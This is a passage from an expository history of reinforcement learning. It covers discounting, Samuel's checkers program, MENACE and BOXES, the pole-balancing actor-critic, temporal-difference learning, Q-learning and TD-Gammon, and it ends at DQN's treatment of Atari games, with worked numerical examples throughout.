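where g is now the policy's own average reward. The weighting is the same before and after a step, so the average value of the next state is again J. The discount factor multiplies every policy's score by the same number and drops out of the ranking.

The workshop confirms the algebra, and gives an odd result at γ = 0.5:

| Policy | Value from good | Value from worn | Long-run share of time good | Score J |
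|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 15.2 | 5.6 | 2/3 | 12 |
| Never repair | 16.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 8 |

Never repairing is better from both starting states, yet it has the lower score. The repair policy scores higher because it keeps the machine in good condition more often, whereas a comparison from a fixed starting state gives both policies a machine in the same condition. Discounting therefore affects the ranking if the designer weights states independently of the policy, for instance by how often the process starts in each. The argument doesn't prove that γ is meaningless in every task, but it does show that a designer who cares about long-run performance in a continuing task already has an average-reward objective and can defend γ only as an aid to learning.

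### Discounting that varies

If γ represents the chance that a process continues, it can differ from state to state. Suppose the workshop has a 10 per cent chance of closing permanently in any period that begins with a good machine, and a 40 per cent chance if the machine is worn. The discount factor is then 0.9 when the machine is good and 0.6 when it is worn, and the Bellman equation still holds with γ(s) in place of γ.

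In Martha White's *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the discount can depend on the transition. Setting the discount to zero when a game ends lets one equation cover tasks with and without an end. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silviu Pitis derived a similar form from axioms about preferences. His discount factor depends on the state and action, and it may exceed 1 for some of them as long as future rewards are still discounted in the long run.

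In *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2014), Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter let the weights depend on the agent's age. They showed that the agent remains consistent if the relative weights of any two future dates stay the same as it ages. The weights need not be exponential. If a reward at step t always has weight 1/t², about half of the weight that remains at step 100 falls on the next 100 steps, and about half of what remains at step 10,000 falls on the next 10,000. The agent looks further ahead as it gets older but has no reason to abandon its plans.

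Language models are often trained without discounting. When a model writes an answer and receives one reward at the end, the sum of rewards is finite without it. If engineers set γ to 0.999 per word, a reward of 1 for a correct answer would be worth 0.61 at the start of a 500-word answer and only 0.37 at the start of a 1,000-word one, so they would be rewarding brevity, perhaps unintentionally. OpenAI applied no discount when it trained its InstructGPT models in 2022. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) also used γ = 1 to train models to solve reasoning problems. Engineers set the horizon in such training by choosing where the episode ends, so a reward on the last word counts in full towards the first, and nothing that happens after the answer is counted.

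## Learning machines before they used decision processes, 1950–1983

Bellman's planner has to know the transition probabilities and the rewards before calculating. In the same years, other researchers built machines that improved by trial and error. Many of their ideas came from the psychology of animal learning. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike had proposed that an animal becomes more likely to repeat an act in a given situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto describe trial-and-error learning and optimal control as largely independent lines of work that later merged.

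The best-known early learning program played checkers. It used techniques that Bellman would have recognized, but it had no reward.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, developed the program in his spare time and showed it on television in February 1956. As Samuel explained in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), no computer could explore every line of play to the end of the game. The program therefore looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score, using a weighted sum that he called the scoring polynomial:

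score = w₁ × piece advantage + w₂ × mobility + w₃ × control of the centre + …

Each term compares the two sides, so a positive score favours the program.

The program usually looked at least three moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and went further if captures were pending. It then worked backwards on the assumption that the opponent would choose the lowest score. Suppose the opponent can answer move A with positions scoring +9 or −2, and move B with positions scoring +3 or +4. The program should choose B, because A would lead to −2, and the present position gets a backed-up score of +3. This is backward induction with an opponent, except that it starts from estimated scores instead of final results.

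Samuel tried two ways of learning. In *rote learning*, the program stored positions from its games with their backed-up scores. If a later three-move search ended at a stored position, the program used the stored score, which already reflected a three-move search, so it was in effect looking six moves ahead.

At first the program could reach a winning position and still fail to win. With two kings against one, nearly every move led to a position with a winning score, so the scores gave the program no basis for choosing the direct route. Samuel fixed this by shrinking a score slightly each time the program backed it up by one move. Quick wins then scored higher than slow ones, and distant losses higher than near ones. The shrinkage worked like a discount factor, though Samuel introduced it to give the program "a sense of direction", not because later wins were worth less.

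The second method, which he called learning by generalization, changed the weights. After each exchange of moves, the program calculated

delta = backed-up score of the present position − earlier score of the previous position

Suppose the program scored the previous position at +1, with +3 from mobility and −2 from control of the centre, and the backed-up score is now +5. Delta is +4, which suggests that the earlier score was too low, so mobility should have had more weight and control of the centre less. The program adjusted the weights indirectly, using a record of how well the sign of each term matched the sign of delta. It used 16 terms at a time and replaced the least useful ones from a reserve list.

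Samuel reasoned that a score matters less the further ahead the program looks, so even a crude scoring polynomial gives better results after a search. The correction moves the immediate score towards the score found by searching. If it worked perfectly, scoring the present board would be as good as searching to the end of the game. In 1988 Sutton called this the earliest and best-known use of a temporal-difference method, in which a later prediction corrects an earlier one.

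### Scores without a reward

The correction makes successive scores agree, but they can agree without measuring how good a position is. In a footnote, Samuel pointed out that the program might keep only terms that have nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board. That number never changes, so delta would always be zero. In the Bellman equation, rewards normally rule out such solutions, but if every reward is zero and γ is 1, any function that gives all states the same value satisfies the equation.

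Samuel relied on piece advantage instead. He calculated this term separately and did not let the program change its weight. He noted that if the term's sign were reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. The sign therefore helped define the program's task. But having more pieces only indicates that a player is likely to win, and the correction did not ensure that higher scores went with more wins.

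The results of games did affect learning during self-play. One copy of the program, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed for a whole game. If Alpha won or was ahead at the end, Beta took over Alpha's weights. After Alpha lost three times, the program usually set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero, in case the search for better weights was stuck. Results therefore helped to select between versions of the scoring polynomial, but the program gave no move credit for leading to a win. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* describes the program as recording whether each position eventually led to a win or a loss, but Samuel's paper describes it as storing calculated scores instead.

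### The playing record

By 1959, Samuel's rote-learning checkers program had stored about 53,000 positions, and he rated it a better-than-average novice. His generalizing version became a better-than-average player after 28 games of self-play, although it could not win some endings with two kings against one.

Samuel's checkers program became famous by beating Robert Nealey in 1962. IBM described Nealey as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces a much less flattering account by Jonathan Schaeffer, whose checkers program, Chinook, later analysed the game. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, and he had never played in the leading tournaments. The position was drawn until he gave the program a king on his 16th move. The program later made a serious mistake, but Nealey missed the chance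 to draw.

Nealey won the rematch by post, winning one game and drawing five. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel also reported that the program lost four postal games to the world champion, Walter Hellman, and drew one hurried game across the board. Schaeffer instead describes eight losses in 1966, four to Hellman and four to his challenger, Derek Oldbury. Either way, the program was far below championship standard, but the 1962 game still convinced many people that computers had mastered checkers. Schaeffer quotes Bellman as predicting in 1965 that the game would be "completely decidable" within ten years.

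By 1967 Samuel had replaced the program's weighted sum with tables that gave a value to each combination of features, and the program learned from the moves in published games between masters. After about 184,000 moves, the tables rated the master's choice above 74 per cent of the alternatives, compared with 63 per cent for the older weighted sum. This tied the scores more closely to good play, but the program was now learning to imitate experts instead of discovering good moves by trial and error.

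The improvement did not last. Samuel admitted in *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, an unpublished epilogue on file in 1983, that even players below master level had learned to lead the program into positions it handled badly. He considered its learning "more a triumph of brute speed than an indication of any essential merit".

### Reinforcement and credit

Psychologists had meanwhile produced simple mathematical models of learning from reward. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, describes an animal that turns right with probability p. If it turns right and gets a reward, the probability becomes

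p′ = θp + (1 − θ)

where θ is between 0 and 1. If it turns right and gets no reward, the probability becomes θp. With θ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, one reward raises p to 0.55 and one failure lowers it to 0.45. Left turns work the same way in reverse. *Reinforcement* here is an operation that makes recent behaviour more or less likely. Whoever supplies it, whom Minsky called the Trainer, needs only to recognize success, not to know how to achieve it.

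The rule doesn't require the animal to maximize its rewards. Suppose food is on the right in 70 per cent of trials and on the left in the rest. p rises after each trial with food on the right and falls after each trial with food on the left, so it settles on average around 0.7. The animal then finds food in about 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of trials, but it would find food in 70 per cent if it always turned right. Minsky saw matching the probabilities of reward in this way as a poor strategy. The example also shows how a reward that changes behaviour differs from a reward in Bellman's sense, which defines the best policy.

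Long tasks raised another difficulty, which Minsky called the *credit-assignment problem*. A game of chess has one result but many decisions, so when a machine wins, it is hard to tell which decisions deserve the credit. Dividing the credit equally among a million decisions can work if they are independent enough, but Minsky thought machines that learned this way were weak problem solvers. For harder problems, in which decisions build on one another in hierarchies, he expected learning to take impossibly long.

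His example of failure was a program by R. M. Friedberg for writing other programs, each 64 instructions long. One task was to combine two bits of data in a simple way. When a program succeeded, Friedberg's method reinforced its individual instructions, although an instruction is useful only in combination with others. The method took about a thousand times as long as random guessing would have.

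Minsky favoured breaking tasks into subgoals and rewarding the machine for reaching each one. Samuel's delta was another promising approach, because the program could learn from every move without waiting for the game's result. More generally, a machine could learn which situations usually came before a reward and treat those situations as rewards. This is called *secondary reinforcement*. But Minsky warned that if these learned rewards could create others, the machine's values might drift away from anything useful. He also doubted that gradual learning of this kind should be central to artificial intelligence.

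### Matchboxes and a falling pole

Donald Michie, a British biologist, built a trial-and-error learner from about three hundred matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. He called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. Gardner (1991) explains in *A Matchbox Game-Learning Machine* that each box had a drawing of a position on it and held coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. The operator found the box for the current position, drew a bead at random and made the corresponding move.

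After the game, the operator went back to every box used. A win added three beads of the colour drawn, a draw added one, and a loss removed the bead. Suppose the opening box starts with four beads each for the centre, a corner and a side, and MENACE opens in a corner:

| Result | Corner beads afterwards | Chance of opening in a corner next time |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 7 of 15 | 47% |
| Draw | 5 of 13 | 38% |
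| Loss | 3 of 11 | 27% |

Unlike Samuel's correction, MENACE learned from the results of games, but it assigned credit crudely, because a bad move in a won game gained as many beads as a good one. Boxes for later moves started with fewer beads, so a single result changed them more. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1963) used a computer simulation to study the effects of such settings.

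In 1968 Michie and R. A. Chambers applied the same idea to a physical task with their BOXES program. A cart on a short track carries a pole on a hinge, and the controller must push the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. BOXES divided the possible positions and speeds of the cart and pole into regions. For each region, it estimated how long the pole usually stayed up after a push to the left and after a push to the right, then chose the direction with the longer time. These times were close to what a planner would call the values of the two actions. But BOXES could update them only after the pole fell, and it didn't use one region's estimates to improve another's.

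### Early contacts with dynamic programming

A few people noticed the connection with planning. Minsky mentioned Bellman in a footnote as a source of methods for problems where working backwards has an exact mathematical solution. John Andreae had built a trial-and-error learner called STELLA by 1963, and according to Sutton and Barto's textbook, a paper he published in 1969 was the first to discuss reinforcement learning in terms of Markov decision processes.

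In 1977, Ian Witten published an adaptive controller for such processes. After each step, it adjusted the value of the state it had just left towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state. Samuel's correction had no reward term. Sutton and Barto consider Witten's paper the earliest publication of this learning rule, but neither his work nor Andreae's, which was not widely known, had much influence on later research.

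### Neurons that seek stimulation

The line of research that did lead to modern reinforcement learning began in 1972, when Harry Klopf, a US Air Force scientist, proposed that each neuron acts as a hedonist. In his hypothesis, excitation is the neuron's equivalent of pleasure and inhibition its equivalent of pain, and the neuron changes its connections to get more excitation and less inhibition. When a neuron fires, the connections that helped make it fire can change for a short time. Excitation during that time strengthens them, and inhibition weakens them.

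This gave the learner something to maximize, but the learner was a single cell. Klopf also believed that whole animals seek goals because their cells do, a claim that would need separate evidence. In the late 1970s, a project at the University of Massachusetts set out to assess the scientific merit of his hypothesis. Its researchers included Andrew Barto and, later, Richard Sutton, a graduate student. Barto (1995) traces their work to Klopf's emphasis on the order in which events reach a neuron, and names Samuel's program as an earlier precursor.

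### The pole-balancing actor-critic

In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (1983), Barto, Sutton and Anderson tested a learning system produced by the project on a simulated version of Michie and Chambers's task. The system received a signal of −1 when the pole leaned more than 12 degrees or the cart hit the end of the track, and 0 at all other times. It had no equations for how the cart and pole would move, and it was never given the correct push.

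One element, the *associative search element*, chose the pushes. It had a weight for each of 162 regions, and a positive weight favoured pushing right. Random noise made it try both directions. The weights for recently visited regions could change, but less so as time passed, as in Klopf's hypothesis. A negative signal then made the element less likely to repeat its recent pushes in those regions.

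By itself, this element learned only from failures, so it had fewer chances to learn as it improved. The second element, the *adaptive critic element*, supplied a signal at every step. It learned a prediction p for each region, which became more negative the sooner failure was likely to come. The signal it sent to the first element was

r̂ = r + γp(now) − p(one step earlier)

where r is the failure signal and γ was 0.95. After a failure, p(now) is zero. The critic used the same signal to correct its own predictions.

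Suppose p is −0.2 when the pole leans slightly and −0.6 when it leans badly:

| What happens | Failure signal r | Critic's signal r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Slight lean becomes a bad lean | 0 | 0.95 × (−0.6) + 0.2 = −0.37 |
| Bad lean becomes a slight lean | 0 | 0.95 × (−0.2) + 0.6 = +0.41 |
| Bad lean becomes a failure | −1 | −1 + 0.6 = −0.40 |

The first element can therefore learn from a push that worsens the lean without waiting for the pole to fall. It can also learn from a push that rescues the pole, even though the outside signal is never positive. The critic provides the secondary reinforcement that Minsky had described, but the failure signal keeps correcting the critic's predictions, which limits the drift he feared. In the simulations, the two elements together learned to keep the pole up much longer than BOXES did over the same number of attempts.

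In hindsight, the critic was estimating a discounted return. Later failures count for less, so a policy that maximizes this return postpones failure for as long as possible. At the simulation's 50 decisions a second, the effective horizon was only 0.4 seconds, which was enough because no immediate gain competed with keeping the pole up.

In 1983, Barto and colleagues described their learning system as a pair of neuronlike elements and compared it with conditioning in animals. They explained how reinforcement changed the elements' behaviour, but did not define an optimal policy for those changes to approach. Barto, Sutton and Watkins later showed how a learning algorithm similar to that of the critic, one of the two elements, fits into the theory of sequential decisions, in which dynamic programming defines the optimal policy.

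## How the planner's model became a model of an agent, 1988–1998

The critic in the 1983 pole-balancing system used each new prediction to correct the previous one. This worked in simulation, but nobody had explained why. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) studied the technique apart from rewards and control, as a way to predict anything that unfolds over time.

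### Correcting one guess by the next

Sutton's example is a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. The forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance on Monday and a 75 per cent chance on Tuesday. The conventional way to learn is to wait until Saturday and compare each forecast with the weather. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* corrects a prediction by the prediction made one step later, so the forecaster can learn from Monday's forecast on Tuesday, by raising predictions for days like Monday. For a value function, the simplest version of the rule is

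V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The learner has just moved from state s to state s′ and received the reward r. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards r + γV(s′).

Learning from a guess can work better than waiting for the real outcome. Suppose a player reaches an unfamiliar position, which leads to one known to lose nine times in ten, and then wins anyway. Someone who learns only from results would rate the unfamiliar position as winning, while TD learning would rate it as poor because of the position it led to. The poor rating is probably right, because the player won through luck later in the game.

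Sutton tested the idea on a random walk. Five positions, B to F, lie in a row with an exit at each end. Every walk starts in the middle, at D, and moves left or right with equal probability until it leaves. The learner has to predict the chance of leaving on the right, which is 1/6 from B, 1/3 from C, and so on up to 5/6 from F.

A setting called λ controls how far back each correction reaches. Suppose every prediction starts at 0.5, α is 0.1, and a walk goes from D to E to F and out on the right:

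| λ | New prediction at D | at E | at F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 0.3 | 0.505 | 0.515 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |

At λ = 1 the prediction for every position on this path moves equally towards the final result, and Sutton proved that this setting produces the same total changes as conventional learning from outcomes. He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learner went through a set repeatedly until its predictions settled, the average error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1. When it went through each set only once, λ = 1 was still the worst, but the best λ was about 0.3, because λ = 0 carries information about the outcome back only one step at a time.

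This result surprised people who knew that the conventional method, given repeated presentations, minimizes error on the training walks. But ten walks are a small sample, and the conventional method also fits their chance variation. With λ = 0, the predictions settle at the values that would be correct if each move's frequency in the training set were its true probability. The learner therefore uses data from every visit to E to estimate D, including visits in walks that took a different route.

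TD learning's advantage over learning from results depends on the Markov assumption, that the present state contains everything relevant to the future. Sutton describes a bad position that usually loses but always wins when reached from a particular unfamiliar position. In that case, TD learning could do worse than learning from results. Planners had made the Markov assumption so that they could calculate, and it was now also the reason that learning was efficient.

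Sutton also proved that, for processes that eventually end, the average predictions at λ = 0 converge to the correct values if the step size is small enough and the learner can represent each state's value independently. He believed this was the first such proof for any TD method. Witten had sketched one in 1977 for his adaptive controller, but Sutton concluded that Witten's theorem was probably false.

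### An animal inside the decision process

Christopher Watkins, of Philips Research Laboratories in England, met Sutton at a workshop in California in 1987 and read the pole-balancing paper repeatedly on the flight home. He recalls in Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025* that the algorithm seemed unrelated to any other theory. He looked for a related theory in the company's small, slightly outdated library and found *Applied Dynamic Programming*, a 1962 book by Bellman and Dreyfus.

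Bellman and Dreyfus assumed that whoever solved the problem knew the whole problem. Watkins considered a small animal or agent that lived inside a Markov decision process, did not know its structure, and experienced it one state at a time. He asked whether it could learn an optimal policy and how much it would have to remember.

Watkins's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), puts the question in terms of behavioural ecology, where biologists already used dynamic programming to calculate an animal's best behaviour. Watkins thought it implausible that animals carry out the usual calculation, so he looked for ways to do it gradually, as the animal gains experience.

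Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, derived TD learning from the Bellman equation. The equation for a policy requires the average reward and the average value of the states that might come next, and a learner without a model knows neither. Instead, it can use the reward it has just received and the estimated value of the state it has just reached. The difference between the two sides of the equation then becomes the correction in the TD rule.

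In the workshop, the best policy makes a good machine worth 62.8 and a worn one 54.5. Running a good machine earns 10, so if it stays good, the sampled right-hand side is 10 + 0.9 × 62.8 = 66.5. If it wears out, the sample is 10 + 0.9 × 54.5 = 59.0. The two samples are equally likely and average 62.8, so once the estimate is right, small steps towards each sample cancel out on average.

Barto and Sutton had come to this work from trial-and-error learning, and Watkins had supplied much of the connection to planning. But they credit Paul Werbos with suggesting such methods first. In a 1977 paper about forecasting global crises, he had proposed what he called heuristic dynamic programming.

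### Q-learning

The TD rule above evaluates a policy but does not find a better one. A planner who knows only V must also know the transition probabilities to work out which action leads to the best states. Watkins avoided this by having the learner store a number for each action in each state. Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The learner can then choose by comparing the numbers for its present state. After each step, *Q-learning* updates one of them:

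Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max<sub>b</sub> Q(s′, b) ]

Suppose the workshop's learner has an estimate of 0 for repairing a worn machine. It repairs one, receives −2 and finds itself with a good machine, which it currently values at 50. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the new estimate is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−2 + 0.9 × 50) = 4.3

The calculation does not use the probability that a machine wears out. With more experience, the learner's value for a good machine approaches 62.8. Its estimates for a worn machine approach 54.5 for repairing it and 53.0 for running it, so the learner may need a lot of experience to tell reliably which action is better.

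The rule uses the best action available in the next state, whatever the learner actually does there, so the learner can experiment by following a different policy while still finding the optimal one.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student, had pointed out that the proof sketched in the thesis did not show this. Their theorem applies to a finite Markov decision process with bounded rewards and γ below 1, and has three further conditions:

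- The learner keeps a separate table entry for every action in every state.
- It tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The step sizes for each entry add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the last condition. They shrink slowly enough for the learner to overcome any bad starting estimate, but quickly enough for chance variation to average out. A constant step size of 0.1 does not meet the condition, so the estimates may keep fluctuating.

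In their proof, Watkins and Dayan imagine writing each of the learner's experiences on a card and stacking the cards in order, with the learner's initial estimates on the bottom card. They then imagine a game played with the stack. A player who wants to repair a worn machine searches down from the top for a card on which the learner repaired a worn machine. With probability α, the player collects the reward on that card, moves to the next state it records, and continues with only the older cards. Otherwise the player discards the card and keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the initial estimate for repairing a worn machine, and the game ends.

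In the example, the player has a 10 per cent chance of getting −2 and moving to a state worth 50, and a 90 per cent chance of getting 0. The expected return is 4.3, the same as the updated Q-value. The two are always equal, so the learner's estimates are the exact optimal values for the card game. As the deck grows, the card game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real process, so the estimates approach the real optimal values.

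The learner has to try everything because it has no model. It can't reject a bad policy on paper, as an analyst can. It discovers that an action is bad by taking it, and the guarantee requires it to keep taking that action. Watkins now says that reinforcement learning "only provides half an algorithm", because someone still has to decide how the learner explores.

### TD-Gammon

The theorem does not cover a learner that estimates values with a neural network, and Watkins had shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table. Backgammon has far too many positions for a table. It is also hard to search because each turn has 21 possible dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each roll, which give several hundred continuations.

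Gerald Tesauro of IBM tried a network anyway. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the network, a function with thousands of adjustable weights. Its input is the number of pieces at each point on the backgammon board, and its four outputs estimate each side's chances of winning normally or winning a gammon, which counts double. Unlike Watkins's imaginary animal, Tesauro's program knew the rules, so it could score the position that each legal move would produce and choose the best move.

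The network started with random weights and chose the moves for both sides. Its first games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. After each move, TD learning adjusted the weights to bring the score of the previous position closer to the score of the new one. The training used the actual result only at the end of the game, when it replaced the score of the new position.

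Tesauro trained a network with 40 internal units, giving it no information about backgammon beyond the rules and the positions of the checkers. After 200,000 games it was a strong intermediate player, roughly equal to Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and won a computer championship in 1989. He then gave the network Neurogammon's hand-made measurements of a position, such as the strength of a blockade. TD-Gammon 1.0 and its successors used these measurements, so the versions that faced top players had not learned everything from self-play. They also used a separate formula from the 1970s to decide when to double the stakes.

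| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 points | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 points | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 point | −0.03 |

Version 2.0 had much more training than version 1.0 and looked one move further ahead. According to *The Neural Network That Mastered Backgammon*, a web page about the program, version 2.1 was trained on 1.5 million games.

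In a game with dice, these samples are too small to show on their own that the program was nearly as good as Robertie. Experts' analysis of its moves is better evidence. Kit Woolsey, then one of the world's highest-rated players, studied dozens of its games and judged its sense of position far better than his own, though he thought people could still beat it in some endings. TD-Gammon also changed how people played certain opening rolls. For 30 years, experts had moved a piece to an exposed but promising point. After the program's analysis favoured a quieter move, nearly all tournament players adopted it.

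Tesauro thought backgammon suited the method unusually well. The dice took the program into varied positions without any deliberate exploration, and even games played at random eventually ended. He warned that a program learning chess or Go by self-play might explore only a narrow set of positions and learn a terrible strategy that worked when the program played itself.

He also noticed that the network's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the difference between many good and bad moves. The program still chose well because the positions it compared on any one turn were similar, so their scores tended to be wrong by the same amount and the errors cancelled.

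### Neuro-dynamic programming

Tsitsiklis (1994) treated Q-learning as a case of stochastic approximation, an existing theory about solving equations from noisy measurements. He combined it with work on parallel computing in which different parts of a calculation update at different times, as the entries in a Q-table do. He thereby gave a more general proof that Q-learning converges, and control theorists could now study it with mathematics they already had.

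In *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (1996), Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis brought the new methods into the theory of dynamic programming and worked out what could be proved when a learner uses approximate values. The "neuro" in the title refers to neural networks. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, recommends the book for a fuller treatment of the subject.

One of its results limits the damage from wrong estimates. Suppose the estimated value of every state is within ε of the optimal value, and a controller who knows the transition probabilities always takes the action that looks best. When the controller compares two actions, the value of what follows may be ε too high for one and ε too low for the other. The chosen action can therefore be worse than the best one by up to 2γε. The same mistake can happen at every step, so the total loss is at most

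2γε / (1 − γ)

With ε = 1, the bound is 18 at γ = 0.9 and 198 at γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is much weaker over a long horizon. TD-Gammon did far better than such a bound suggests, because the bound allows for errors that always favour the wrong action. The book could not explain why errors did so little harm in backgammon, and designers had no assurance that the same would be true in other tasks.

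### The analyst and the agent

By 1998 Sutton and Barto had collected these methods in the first edition of their textbook, which contains a diagram that became the standard picture of reinforcement learning. It shows the agent and the environment as two boxes. One arrow carries the agent's action to the environment, and two others carry the next state and the reward back. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the textbook's chapter on the subject, any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour can be reduced to these three signals.

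Sutton and Barto draw the line between agent and environment according to what the agent can control, not at the surface of a body. Anything the agent cannot change at will is outside it, which for a robot usually includes the motors and sensors. The calculation of reward is also outside, even if it takes place in the robot's own computer, because it defines the task.

The table compares the agent in this diagram with the analyst in Howard's work for Sears.

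| | Howard's analyst | Sutton and Barto's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the model? | The analyst, from the company's records | Possibly nobody. The agent can learn from experience without it |
| Who sets the reward? | The company, which wants profit | The designer, who places it in the environment |
| Who acts? | The company's staff | The agent, at every step |
| Who can overrule? | The company's managers | Nobody in the diagram, though the designer can change or stop the system |
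| What does "optimal" claim? | That the policy is the best one for the model, and good advice if the model is accurate | That the policy has the highest expected return. The agent may only approach it |

Replacing the model with samples is a mathematical change that also alters the effect of a poor first policy. An analyst with a model can solve the equations exactly before anyone mails a catalogue, so a poor first guess wastes only computing time. A learner acts on its poor first guess, and its actions also determine which data it sees. The convergence guarantee applies only in the limit, and Barto puts more weight on continued improvement than on reaching optimal behaviour.

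The idea that an agent receives its reward comes partly from the mathematics. In the Bellman equation, r(s, a) is a function for ranking policies, and nothing in the equation requires anyone to receive the reward. At Sears, the rewards used to rank catalogue-mailing policies were profits that went to the company. But a learner that works from samples needs a number as input to its update rule after each step, whereas the analyst had a column of figures.

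The mathematics defines which policies are better but does not include a desire for reward, so saying that the agent *seeks* reward is an interpretation. Suppose the workshop's designer subtracts 20 from every reward, so that running a good machine gives −10, running a worn one −16 and repairing one −22. Every value falls by 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200, and the best policy is still to repair. An observer might have described the agent as pursuing rewards before the change and might now describe it as limiting its suffering, although its choices are the same. The designer could also reverse every sign, call the numbers costs and have the agent minimize them.

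### The same change in economics

Economists had already turned planning methods into descriptions of behaviour. In the 1950s the US Air Force and Navy paid a group at the Carnegie Institute of Technology to work out rules for production and stock. According to Klein's *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies at the Carnegie Institute*, a middle manager had to be able to set up a rule with a few hours' work on a desk calculator, and someone with no mathematical training had to be able to update it in five minutes a month.

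John Muth, a member of the group, worked out the conditions under which a forecasting rule that the planners used for convenience would give the best possible forecast. He later proposed *rational expectations*, the assumption that the people in an economist's model make forecasts that agree with the model's own predictions.

Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott applied this assumption to a whole industry in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1971). Demand varies at random, and each firm invests to maximize the expected present value of its profits, with correct expectations about prices. They showed that the industry then behaves as if a single planner were using dynamic programming to maximize a discounted measure of the benefit to consumers, net of costs. Although no such planner exists and no firm has to solve the planner's problem, economists could use the planner's calculation to predict what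 a market would do.

Klein describes legacies of the military work in later macroeconomics, including the practice of modelling an individual as a collection of decision rules and the metaphor of a "benevolent social planner", which replaced the metaphor of the market's invisible hand. She finds it ironic that tools for central planning ended up in theories that warned governments against planning.

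The economists' version is a claim about existing people and firms, so evidence can count against it. Rust finds little support for the assumption that they are perfect maximizers. Reinforcement-learning researchers know that reward drives the learner's updates because they built it that way, but that doesn't establish what the finished system will do.

### Is "agent" only a label?

There is a good case that none of this vocabulary matters, because the algorithms and theorems are the same whichever terms are used. Sutton and Barto explain in a footnote that they write "agent", "environment" and "action" instead of the engineers' "controller", "controlled system" and "control signal" because their own terms are "meaningful to a wider audience". When they addressed engineers, they used the engineers' language, as in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto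 and Williams, 1992), which presents the field as a branch of control. Their 1989 paper with Watkins has a "decision maker" who receives "payoff", and Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis mostly write about minimizing costs.

This is right about the proofs, but the word affected which questions people asked. The new picture helped Watkins, who found Q-learning by asking what a small animal could learn inside the model, a question that an analyst with good records has no reason to ask.

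The model can also suggest things that nobody has established. According to Royal Holloway's page on Q-learning, the idea that animals or learning agents live in a Markov decision process has dominated the field ever since, and researchers have perhaps not examined it enough. An animal has no designer who chose its reward and put it outside the animal's control, so the claim that an animal maximizes a reward is a hypothesis about its behaviour.

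The diagram also changes where other people appear. Suppose the workshop's manager sometimes cancels a repair. For Howard's analyst, the manager is the client, who can reject the recommendation. In the diagram, everything outside the agent belongs to the environment, so the manager's cancellations, like rust and metal fatigue, are part of the probability that the machine is still worn after the agent chooses to repair it.

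## From Atari games to language models, 2013–2026

Researchers who tried methods similar to TD-Gammon's on chess, Go and checkers had less success, and for almost twenty years many believed the approach suited only backgammon. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues returned to it with a deep neural network (one with several layers). Their program, the deep Q-network (DQN), learned seven Atari 2600 video games from the screen image. It beat all earlier learning programs on six of them and a human expert on three. In 2015 the same group at DeepMind extended the work to 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*.

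DQN and the systems that followed it each required people to define the states, actions, rewards and end of the task. These choices affected what each system learned.

### A video game as a decision process

A console game has an internal state, but DQN received only the picture and the score. In Pong, one picture shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so a single picture is not a Markov state. Mnih and colleagues formally defined the state as the whole sequence of pictures and actions so far, which leaves out nothing relevant from the past. But the network needed an input of fixed size, so they gave it only the last four pictures. These show the ball's direction, but not an object that left the screen a minute ago, so the state is only approximately Markov.

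Every fourth frame, DQN chose an action from the 4 to 18 joystick and button commands that the game allowed. The reward was the change in score. Games score on very different scales, so to use the same settings for all of them, the designers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 during training. They acknowledged that this kept DQN from distinguishing large gains from small ones. With clipped rewards, the workshop would do best never to repair its machine, because a worn machine would earn as much as a good one.

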